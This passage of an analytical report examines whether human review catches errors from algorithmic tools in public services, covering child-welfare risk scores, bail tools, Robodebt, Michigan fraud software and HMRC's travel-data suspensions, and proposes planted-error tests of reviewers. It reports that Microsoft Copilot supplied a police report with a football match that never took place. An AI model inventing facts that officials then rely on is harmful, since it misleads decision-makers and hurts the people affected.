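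These interviews covered only 13 participants in one office, so they can't show how common such pressure is. In a 2024 summary of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that some screeners felt pressured or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, but concluded that staff had used the tool prudently. Both accounts may be accurate, since staff can override many scores and still hold back from overriding some they think are wrong.

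### Two comparisons of racial gaps

Researchers have also used Allegheny's data to debate whether human review makes a tool fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool's decisions would have led to investigations of Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than that of white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. A GroupLens summary of the same work, published under the same title (2022), gives slightly different figures for the tool alone, with 68% of Black children and 50% of white children investigated.

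This apparent success for human review comes from a comparison with a tool-only policy that never existed. A department deciding whether to buy a tool needs to compare staff who have it with staff who don't. Fogliato and colleagues provide both comparisons, counting any report that involved at least one Black child.

| Who decides | Reports involving a Black child investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
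|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

On these figures, staff prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the tool did not narrow it. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using data from 2010 to 2020, found instead that the tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, from a starting gap of 11. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which the county's software selected "investigate" by default. They also found that missed cases and unnecessary investigations both fell for Black and white children, judging by which children were later removed from home.

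In one case, staff discretion reduced the disparity that the tool would have caused alone, and in another, the tool's defaults reduced a disparity that staff had caused alone. These findings don't conflict, because their baselines differ, but they make it hard to claim that human review always corrects a tool's bias or that following the tool more closely always introduces bias.

A racial gap does not measure error, because a fair service might investigate more children from a group that really does face more danger. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, which covered the next two years, but that staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Without agreement on which of those matters, nobody can say how many of the staff's overrides were correct.

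### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence if released before trial. They have more independence than hotline screeners. Supporters expected these tools to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later research found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges varied widely in how far they followed the recommendations.

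Human overrides can make outcomes less equal. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often, so more white defendants benefited from its lenient recommendations. Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting decisions were more racially unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the tool's recommendations. In their own study in Allegheny, however, they found that human discretion made the tool's results more equal.

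Government Communications' toolkit on hidden AI risks makes a stronger claim, that 90% of human overrides added bias. The figure probably comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. That paper found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Its 90% is therefore a share of judges, not overrides, and it reflects the quality of their decisions, not how many were biased.

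The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The paper suggests that they made better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Discouraging all overrides, as a department might do if it read only the toolkit's version, would also discourage the good ones. The department would do better to find out which of its reviewers override well. To do that, it needs data on the outcomes of each reviewer's cases, which few departments collect.

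An older case in Maryland resembles the accident in Allegheny. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence for a crime, and Bushway and colleagues (2012) studied how judges responded. As Fogliato and colleagues describe it, judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Because people rather than software made the mistakes, the case can't show how judges respond to automated recommendations, but it does show that a reviewer may catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other.

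Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A single catch rate for both kinds of error would hide this difference in both places. The difference matters because an error that staff rarely catch may be the one that leads to an unnecessary investigation of a family or the wrong sentence for a defendant.

### Benefit advances and asylum interviews in Britain

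There is much less evidence from Britain, and most of it comes from government departments themselves. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) analysed the fairness of its model for Universal Credit advances, which sends suspicious requests to an employee who can't see the risk rating. The February 2024 analysis, which campaigners later obtained under freedom-of-information law, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in who was wrongly flagged. It did not cover race, sex or religion.

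DWP offered reassurance that a person makes the final decision, but the analysis examined whose requests reached that person and provides little information about what happened next. To show that review removes the disparities, DWP would have to publish the same breakdown for requests that employees refused, along with a test of whether the refusals were right. Even perfect reviewers couldn't remove all of the harm, because people the model wrongly picks out have to wait for the review, and people who ask for an advance usually need the money quickly.

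The Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The Home Office removed these summaries from the pilot, which was a sensible way to protect claimants but lost the best chance to learn whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults.

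The time saving could come from caseworkers checking faster or checking less, as could DWP's saving of three minutes per case in medical matching. The Home Office could find out which by comparing how often caseworkers open the transcript, and how long they keep it open, with and without a summary.

### How often officials override

Override rates vary widely. In Allegheny County, staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports that came with a mandatory flag when the scores were faulty. An earlier study cited by the county's Department of Human Services put the figure at about a quarter. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The campaign group Panoptykon reported that staff changed fewer than 1% of the assigned profiles.

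The Polish figure puts an upper limit on the share of errors staff could have caught, though neither figure measures how well the check worked. If the software put at least 5% of people in the wrong profile, staff corrected no more than a fifth of the mistakes. Allegheny's figure sets no useful upper limit, but staff overrode a third of flags, which is too many to be occasional exceptions. Either the tool flagged many families who didn't need a visit, or staff decided against visiting many who did.

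Staff who worked without the score, or who later ignored it, probably missed some children who needed help. According to the county, before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. Fogliato and colleagues found that, after its introduction, screeners investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 65%, and that the extra investigations were at least as likely to lead to services as earlier ones.

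### Why child-welfare staff deferred less

Child protection workers seem to follow their tools less than the caseworkers in Los Angeles followed a chatbot. Time alone doesn't explain the difference, because teams in Douglas County spent an average of twelve minutes on each report, about the same as the official in the hypothetical benefits office spends on a case. But the teams discussed the evidence aloud as a group, and anyone who wanted to accept a doubtful score had to say so in front of colleagues.

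They also formed a view before they saw the score. In Allegheny, too, Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who assessed the family and made a recommendation before running the tool. This probably protects against over-reliance, which would fit Buçinca's results on deciding first. But people who have already made up their minds may also disregard a correct score, as the Douglas County transcripts suggest. None of these field studies compared showing the score early with showing it late in the same office, so the size of either effect is unknown.

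Default rules appear to change decisions more than scores do. In regressions by Fogliato and colleagues, introducing the tool did not significantly strengthen the general link between a family's score and the decision, but decisions changed substantially for reports in the range for a mandatory flag. Rittenhouse and colleagues similarly found that the tool's effect on racial gaps came mostly from reports with a default. If a department wants staff to follow a tool, a default with a form to fill in will influence them more than a score alone.

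Requiring staff to give reasons only when they disagree with a tool makes over-reliance more likely. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a paradox in which staff either ignore a tool that only advises them or need a rule to make them follow it. They suggest that agencies could investigate every case with a high-risk score by default, unless the team gives reasons not to. This might work well if the tool is usually right and managers welcome good reasons. Allegheny had a similar rule, and some staff stopped giving reasons because they thought nobody was listening. A department could reduce the imbalance by also asking staff for a one-sentence explanation in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the tool.

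Whether a human check catches errors depends most on whether the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. A screener has heard the caller's voice and may know that the father is in jail, so she has independent grounds to disagree. An official who checks an income category against the same bank statements that the tool used has no such grounds. The Allegheny results are therefore most relevant to tools that use only part of the information in a case, such as risk scores that exclude the current allegation. They are weaker evidence that officials would catch the errors of a tool that processes the whole file and produces a summary for them.

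Staff also need to find out when they were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had referred or turned away, so they had little opportunity to improve. The county never shows the score to the investigator who visits the family, which is a useful way to keep it from directly influencing that second judgement. If screeners received the investigators' findings alongside the original scores, they could learn which kinds of score to doubt, but they would still hear nothing about most of the families they had decided not to investigate.

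## Inquiries and audits after failures

An inquiry starts with decisions that have already gone wrong and works backwards. It can obtain emails, question witnesses and compare what staff did with what the rules required, so it can explain why an error got through in more detail than most field studies can. It is a poor guide to how often errors get through, because governments hold inquiries only after failures and would have no reason to investigate an office whose reviewers caught every wrong decision.

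Reports on these failures often blame a lack of human oversight, which can mean three different problems. In the invented benefits case, the official had the bank statements in the file but deferred to the tool and approved the wrong label. He would have lacked the information to object if he had seen only the label and the £900 figure, or the authority to object if the software hadn't let him change the label. If the software had cut the award and sent the letter by itself, no one would have reviewed the decision.

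The claimant loses £400 a month in each version, but only deference is strictly over-reliance, because only then did someone accept an output they could and should have questioned.

### Robodebt: no reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpaid benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. Without that proof, it demanded repayment.

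Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the full year, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits.

Under Robodebt, no official checked that inference before the letter went out. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Compliance officers had previously reviewed such mismatches by hand. Under the scheme, only the person accused of owing the debt was in a position to spot an error, and they might need payslips from years earlier because the scheme went back to 2010–11. The government wrongly recovered more than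 $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

Public criticism of Centrelink's automated debt scheme had grown by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017. *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) says that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. But the Ombudsman also concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not.

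The Ombudsman had reached that conclusion without the full facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the investigation. According to the Royal Commission, she met with the Ombudsman's staff but didn't tell them about legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The staff later received the advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied.

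Robodebt is weak evidence about over-reliance by caseworkers, although it is often cited in discussions of the problem. The department had removed the caseworker's check, and the outside body that reviewed the scheme lacked information it needed.

### Michigan: decisions with and without an investigator

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to identify fraud and assess penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The software decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups.

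| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 9,900 of the findings that the agency reversed had therefore gone to an investigator first. The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved, but this may be because the software sent them different kinds of cases from those it decided alone. The figures also leave out anyone the investigators cleared. The next table shows three catch rates that would each lead to a reversal rate of 44%, assuming that investigators never cleared anyone who had committed fraud.

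| Share of referrals that were wrong | Referrals needed | Wrong referrals stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 22,589 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 25,300 | 2,700 | 21% |
| 85% | 84,300 | 61,700 | 86% |

The last row is probably too generous, since it requires nearly four referrals for every fraud finding. But nobody can rule out any of the three without knowing how many people investigators cleared.

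The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The mistake in those cases was about intent, which can't be determined from a wage record.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. As with Robodebt, this could make someone who had worked for only part of the period appear to have worked while claiming. An investigator with only the quarterly total couldn't tell which weeks the person had worked. Averaging was also agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who accepted the result may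 have been following instructions rather than deferring to software.

The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often reluctant to provide one. Some of the original findings may therefore have been right.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. The original investigator could perhaps have done the same, but the update doesn't show whether investigators had time. Over-reliance is most likely in the 5%, or about 340 cases, where there had been no overpayment. The agency says it can't support a fraud finding without an overpayment, so an investigator should have checked for one. Even then, the error may not have been visible in the file. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data often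 left the system without all the information it needed.

The 93% in that title comes from an early review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figure in December, when Congressman Sander Levin used it to call for a review of every case the computer had decided. The 85% from the completed review is the better figure.

### HMRC: a decision without the payroll check

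HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office match its records against airline data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data recorded intentions to travel. A parent who missed a flight, or flew out and came back by ferry, could appear to have left the country permanently.

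HMRC knew about this weakness. In a 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff checked payroll records for evidence that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout in August 2025, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check required too much judgement for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff still made each decision to suspend payments, but according to the audit they lacked the main record that could have contradicted the travel data. It is unclear whether they would have deferred to the travel data even with the payroll records.

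HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that about 14,400 of them had turned out to be eligible and 9,300 ineligible by late July 2026. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people affected were eligible. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic, and the data did not record them crossing the land border.

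Both totals are slightly uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply, so the ineligible group may include some eligible families. HMRC also began to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, so it may have confirmed some ineligible people as eligible.

Judging by the audit's figures, running the missing check first might have spared more than a third of the eligible families who lost their payments. When HMRC ran a simplified version after the problems emerged, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 37% of the number it eventually confirmed as eligible. Around 9,000 other families would still have lost their payments for a time, because payroll records leave out some people, including the self-employed. A more useful change for them came in 2026, when HMRC began giving claimants a month to provide evidence before suspending payments.

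At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff had agreed to move the payroll check. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the project and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. HMRC did have a data-protection assessment, which rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable" and the severity of harm as "minimal", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. Yet 46% of the matches investigated in the pilot had involved people who were eligible or whom the payroll check removed. On the UK toolkit's scale, a 46% chance would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood, even for a single case.

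Phone calls from claimants rose in early October, and journalists and the Treasury Committee soon took up the issue. HMRC's own indicators tracked matters such as the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented, but none directly measured what claimants were going through. The total number of Child Benefit complaints didn't rise, so a manager who relied on complaints as a warning would have missed thousands of wrong suspensions.

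### West Midlands Police: an invented football match

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on events, decided that Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a later report to the group, the force described a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The chief inspector of constabulary reported in a letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), that a member of the force attributed the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

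This failure fits the strict definition of over-reliance best of the four. Anyone preparing the report could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures, and checking intelligence was part of the force's job. But some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence didn't help prepare it. The officer who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force.

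Senior officers, by contrast, didn't initially know that anyone had used Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. He told MPs in December that the claim came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search, before correcting himself in writing. He could hardly have allowed for the weaknesses of a tool he didn't know staff had used, but he could have asked for the source of the claim. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

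Confirmation bias, rather than automation bias, may explain why the false match stayed in the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which gave too much weight to evidence that Maccabi's supporters were dangerous, and the false match suited that argument. Cooke also lists seven other inaccuracies in the report without attributing any of them to AI. One is the claim that Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group. However, the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam did originate with Copilot, so AI may have contributed to more of the errors than Cooke's letter indicates.

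It is also unclear how much Copilot influenced the ban. The safety group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the invented match appeared in the report for its 24 October meeting, when it was supposed to consider the issue afresh. But the committee says a police letter of 10 October already contained some information from an AI search. The ban affected every Maccabi supporter who wanted an away ticket, though neither inquiry gives a number.

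The safety group was a second check, and it also failed. The committee said the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The committee also concluded that such groups aren't equipped to challenge police evidence when a safety decision has wider political consequences. The group therefore failed partly because it deferred to the police and partly because it lacked the capacity to object.

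The errors became public because somebody leaked the report. The *Sunday Times* put the report's claims to the Dutch police, who disputed several of them, and questions from MPs and inspectors followed. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had told the officer who spoke to them, because the officer had thrown away his handwritten notes.

### Blame and legitimacy

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made each decision to suspend payments, so it had not used automated decision-making. That may be accurate, but it makes claimants sound better protected than they were.

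Ben Green argued in 2022 that government policies requiring human oversight can do harm. They assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policy provides reassurance without much protection, and an agency can use that reassurance to justify a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that these policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. Blame can then fall on the official who approved the output, even though somebody else bought the tool and set the caseload.

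Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes the problem worse. In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop can change what the machine does. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" only receives information. They use the term "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for the use of such language to make a system look better than it is. They also point to a legal incentive, since some data-protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions. The UK's requirement of meaningful involvement should limit that incentive if it is enforced.

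The complaint about loops seems overstated for some tools, since a benefits official who can change a label sends an instruction back to the system, whether or not he uses that power well. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't document an agency using a nominal reviewer to avoid responsibility. Its more useful recommendation is to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

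The four failures support the argument about legitimacy better than the one about blame. HMRC's manual decisions made the process sound safer than it was. But none of the inquiries placed the main blame on a front-line reviewer. The National Audit Office, for instance, criticised HMRC's governance rather than its temporary staff. Inquiries may be unusual in examining the senior levels of an organisation. When a claimant challenges a single decision, the caseworker's approval may be the only human action on record.

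The main reply to Green is that removing the reviewer can leave people with nobody to hear their objections. AIhub argues that automating people out of Robodebt denied those affected any recourse or understanding of the decision. Outside tribunals were a poor substitute, correcting only 0.05% of robodebts, according to *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023). It contrasts the scheme with a Swedish student welfare programme whose case officers explained decisions and let people correct wrong information immediately. HMRC also needed people to repair its mistake, so it set up a dedicated team to take claimants' calls.

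This is a good reason to employ someone who can listen to a claimant and change the decision, but a weaker reason to have an official approve outputs in advance, which is the kind of oversight Green's argument most undermines. A department could do both, but not count advance approval as a working control until it had evidence that officials caught errors.

Hearing objections can't replace that evidence, because many people don't object. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of all cases that were appealed or re-examined.

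## Measuring a human check with planted errors

Appeals and inquiries find only the errors that somebody has noticed. A department can measure directly what share of errors its officials catch by planting wrong outputs in their ordinary work, recording how many they correct, and withdrawing the test cases before any affects a payment. The test has known right answers, which most field studies lack, and takes place while officials have a real queue to clear, unlike most experiments.

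### Threat images and undercover testers

Airports have used this method for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener found the threat and gives her feedback. The threat exists only on the screen, so nobody has to remove it from the bag. Many countries require these systems. At many airports, following EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

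At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies reported rates between about 80% and 90%.

Results have been far worse in undercover tests at American checkpoints, where investigators try to carry fake weapons or explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff. In 2015, the TSA failed 67 of 70 tests, a catch rate of about 4%, according to an ABC News report quoted in Security Magazine. In one test, an alarm correctly stopped the investigator, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. For the 2017 tests, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". Bach (2017) notes that this was still an improvement on 2015. These figures all come from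 the press because the official rates are classified.

The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General also tested how well officers worked with software that marks possible threats on a generic outline of the passenger's body. This task resembles an official checking an AI tool's output. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) could tell the Senate only that the results were "troubling and disappointing". He attributed screening weaknesses to both technology failures and human error, so a failed undercover test doesn't always mean a person missed something visible.

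The gap between 88% and 4% comes partly from the choice of test. A TSA official wrote in 2013 that testers often make undercover tests "as difficult as possible", according to ABC News, and the agency's head at the time called the testers "super terrorists" who know exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Projected threats come from a fixed library and test only how well a screener reads an image. A benefits department could likewise get almost any catch rate it wanted by planting easier or harder errors. It should mostly plant the kinds of error its tool makes, in roughly the same proportions, because nobody is deliberately hiding mistakes from its officials.

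### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Even trained radiologists and TSA officers miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

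People seem to adjust their searching to how often targets appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects, answer sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms.

An official checking a tool is looking for wrong outputs, which become rarer as the tool gets more accurate. Even when a tool is wrong 5% of the time, its errors are far rarer than the targets in most laboratory tasks. Some real searches have much rarer targets still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

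This doesn't make an accurate tool worse overall. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of the 500 targets at the high frequency, but only 3 of the 10 targets at the low one. A department still has to measure the catch rate again after each large improvement in the tool, with errors about as rare as in ordinary work.

The size of the effect in a benefits office is unknown. These studies mostly involve looking for something in a picture, while reading bank statements is slower and more deliberate.

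### Tests of people who work with AI

Software engineers already plant faults to test AI systems. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) that the organisers had planted in software. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, which suggests that their success on the planted faults reflected a more general ability. The rules banned human help, so the result does not measure how well human reviewers catch errors.

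Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes that competition and proposes a similar test for the people who oversee AI in software security. Organisations would track over time the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and periodically measure how many they catch without the AI. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment.

The Los Angeles trial with SNAP caseworkers is the nearest example from public services, but it didn't involve live work. None of the seven British transparency records described earlier reports a planted-error test of live work. The Government Communications toolkit mostly suggests training, briefings and monitoring as remedies for poor quality assurance. These sources suggest that planted-error tests of live work aren't routine in British government, but they are too few to establish that no public service has published one.

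### Choosing the errors

The best source of planted errors is the tool's own mistakes. For example, a specialist could re-examine a random sample of the invented benefits tool's outputs, find that it sometimes labels holiday pay as earnings, and reproduce that mistake in other files. A second specialist, without being told what the mistake is, should then confirm that each file contains enough evidence to reveal it.

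The department should also plant some omissions by removing flags that the tool correctly raised. Otherwise it will measure only how well officials respond to what is on the screen.

Planted errors are hard to make realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with projected threats, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a bag. If screeners learn to recognise fakes, their detection rate will overstate how many real threats they would find.

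A benefits office would make the same mistake if it invented a short, tidy file with three payments, one of them plainly wrong. A copy of a real closed case, with the claimant's identity changed and the clutter left in, would be harder to recognise as a test.

Ghanem offers a way to check whether planted errors are too easy. The department divides the share of the tool's own errors that reviewers miss by the share they miss among errors from another source:

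**Ratio = miss rate on the tool's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors**

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss invented and real errors at the same rate. If officials miss 20% of the errors that a specialist invented but 40% of the tool's real errors, the ratio is 2, and a department that relied on the invented errors would estimate only half the true number of uncaught errors. To measure the ratio, a department needs real errors, which it can get only by re-examining cases, but a few dozen errors would be enough to show a large difference.

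Withdrawing the planted cases needs as much care as planting them. If the department changed a label in a live claim and the official missed it, a real person could lose money. Using copies of claims avoids this, provided the payment system can recognise a test case and block both the payment and the letter. Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and confirm that each one has been withdrawn. A department whose systems can't recognise and block test cases should run the test on a training version of the software, although officials would then know they were being tested.

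### How many errors to plant

Suppose a service handles 20,000 cases a year and its tool is wrong in 5% of them, or 1,000. Officials catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. The best estimate is therefore that the service lets through 200 errors a year. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so the number is probably between 110 and 330. The next table shows how this range narrows with more planted errors if the measured catch rate stays at 80%.

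| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 80 to 420 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 110 to 330 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 130 to 290 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 150 to 260 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 160 to 240 |

Planting 400 errors instead of 50 takes eight times the work and narrows the range by almost two-thirds. Fifty is a reasonable start for a department that has never measured its catch rate, because even a range of 110 to 330 rules out both "almost none" and "most of them".

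The ranges are somewhat too narrow because the calculation assumes that the tool's 5% error rate is exact, although it is also an estimate, and that each catch is independent. If one careless official handled half the planted cases, the result would depend heavily on that official, so the department should spread the planted cases across officials, days and types of case.

It should also include outputs it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. Even a 1% false override rate would add 190 errors a year.

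Officials would take about nine hours to review 50 planted cases at eleven minutes each. If specialists spent another two hours preparing, checking and withdrawing each one, the whole test would take about 110 hours a year, compared with nearly 3,700 hours for reviewing all 20,000 cases. Precision depends on the number of planted errors rather than the number of cases, so a service with two million cases could run the same test with about the same staff time. The test would be much harder to justify for a small team with 300 cases a year.

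### Comparing with unaided review

If officials catch 40 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 80%, the tool didn't necessarily mislead them on the other ten, since they might have got those cases wrong without it. To find out, the department can give the same files to other officials with the tool's output hidden, choosing at random who sees which version. If the unaided group gets 48 of 50 right and the aided group only 40, the tool's suggestions are probably causing some of the errors. If both groups get 40 right, the cause is probably something else.

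Government Communications recommends regular comparisons of AI-assisted and human-only decisions, though it does so to find discriminatory outcomes. Planted errors would make the comparison more informative because the department would know which decisions were right.

Small tests will reveal only large differences. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors without the tool and 40 of 50 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. To reliably detect a true drop from 90% to 80%, the department would need about 200 planted errors in each group. The same applies to testing whether training has worked.

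### Secrecy and staff trust

Officials can know that tests take place, but they shouldn't know which cases are tests. In 2009 an Inspector General's report criticised a message to TSA staff that described undercover testers' methods and appearance. According to Defense Daily, the message said that the testers travelled as a couple and that the woman's ID showed someone of a different ethnicity. A senior official tried to recall it within 14 minutes but never told the Inspector General that the tests had been compromised. A benefits office has the same weakness on a smaller scale if the team leader who plants the errors sits beside the reviewers.

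Somebody outside the office should therefore run the test, or at least repeat part of it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared results when airport staff and headquarters staff ran the same undercover tests, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017, and concluded that the TSA had been unable to ensure the quality of the results. Ghanem adds that organisations should keep their planted faults secret and change them regularly, since people or systems can learn a fixed set.

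Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the test against them. Before it starts, the department should consult them and their representatives, and agree who will see individual results and how an official can dispute a "miss" that was a defensible judgement. Ranking officials by their results would also be unreliable, because each sees few planted errors. If five officials each receive ten, one with a true catch rate of 80% has about a 12% chance of catching six or fewer, so the department would often retrain people who had only been unlucky.

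Airports do use individual results, but each screener sees many more projected threats than a benefits official would see planted errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which screeners said the projection system made their work more engaging. Benefits officials might feel the same about prompt feedback, but they are less likely to welcome it if the first test leads to a warning letter.

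### When the test makes people more careful

Planting errors makes errors more common, which could itself raise the catch rate. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking students to find a rare letter among similar ones, with and without extra planted targets. In one of four experiments, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew students' attention to similar-looking items.

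A department that planted only mislabelled holiday pay might therefore make its officials better at spotting that error but not others. The catch rate it measured would then be high because it had taught them to look for that error.

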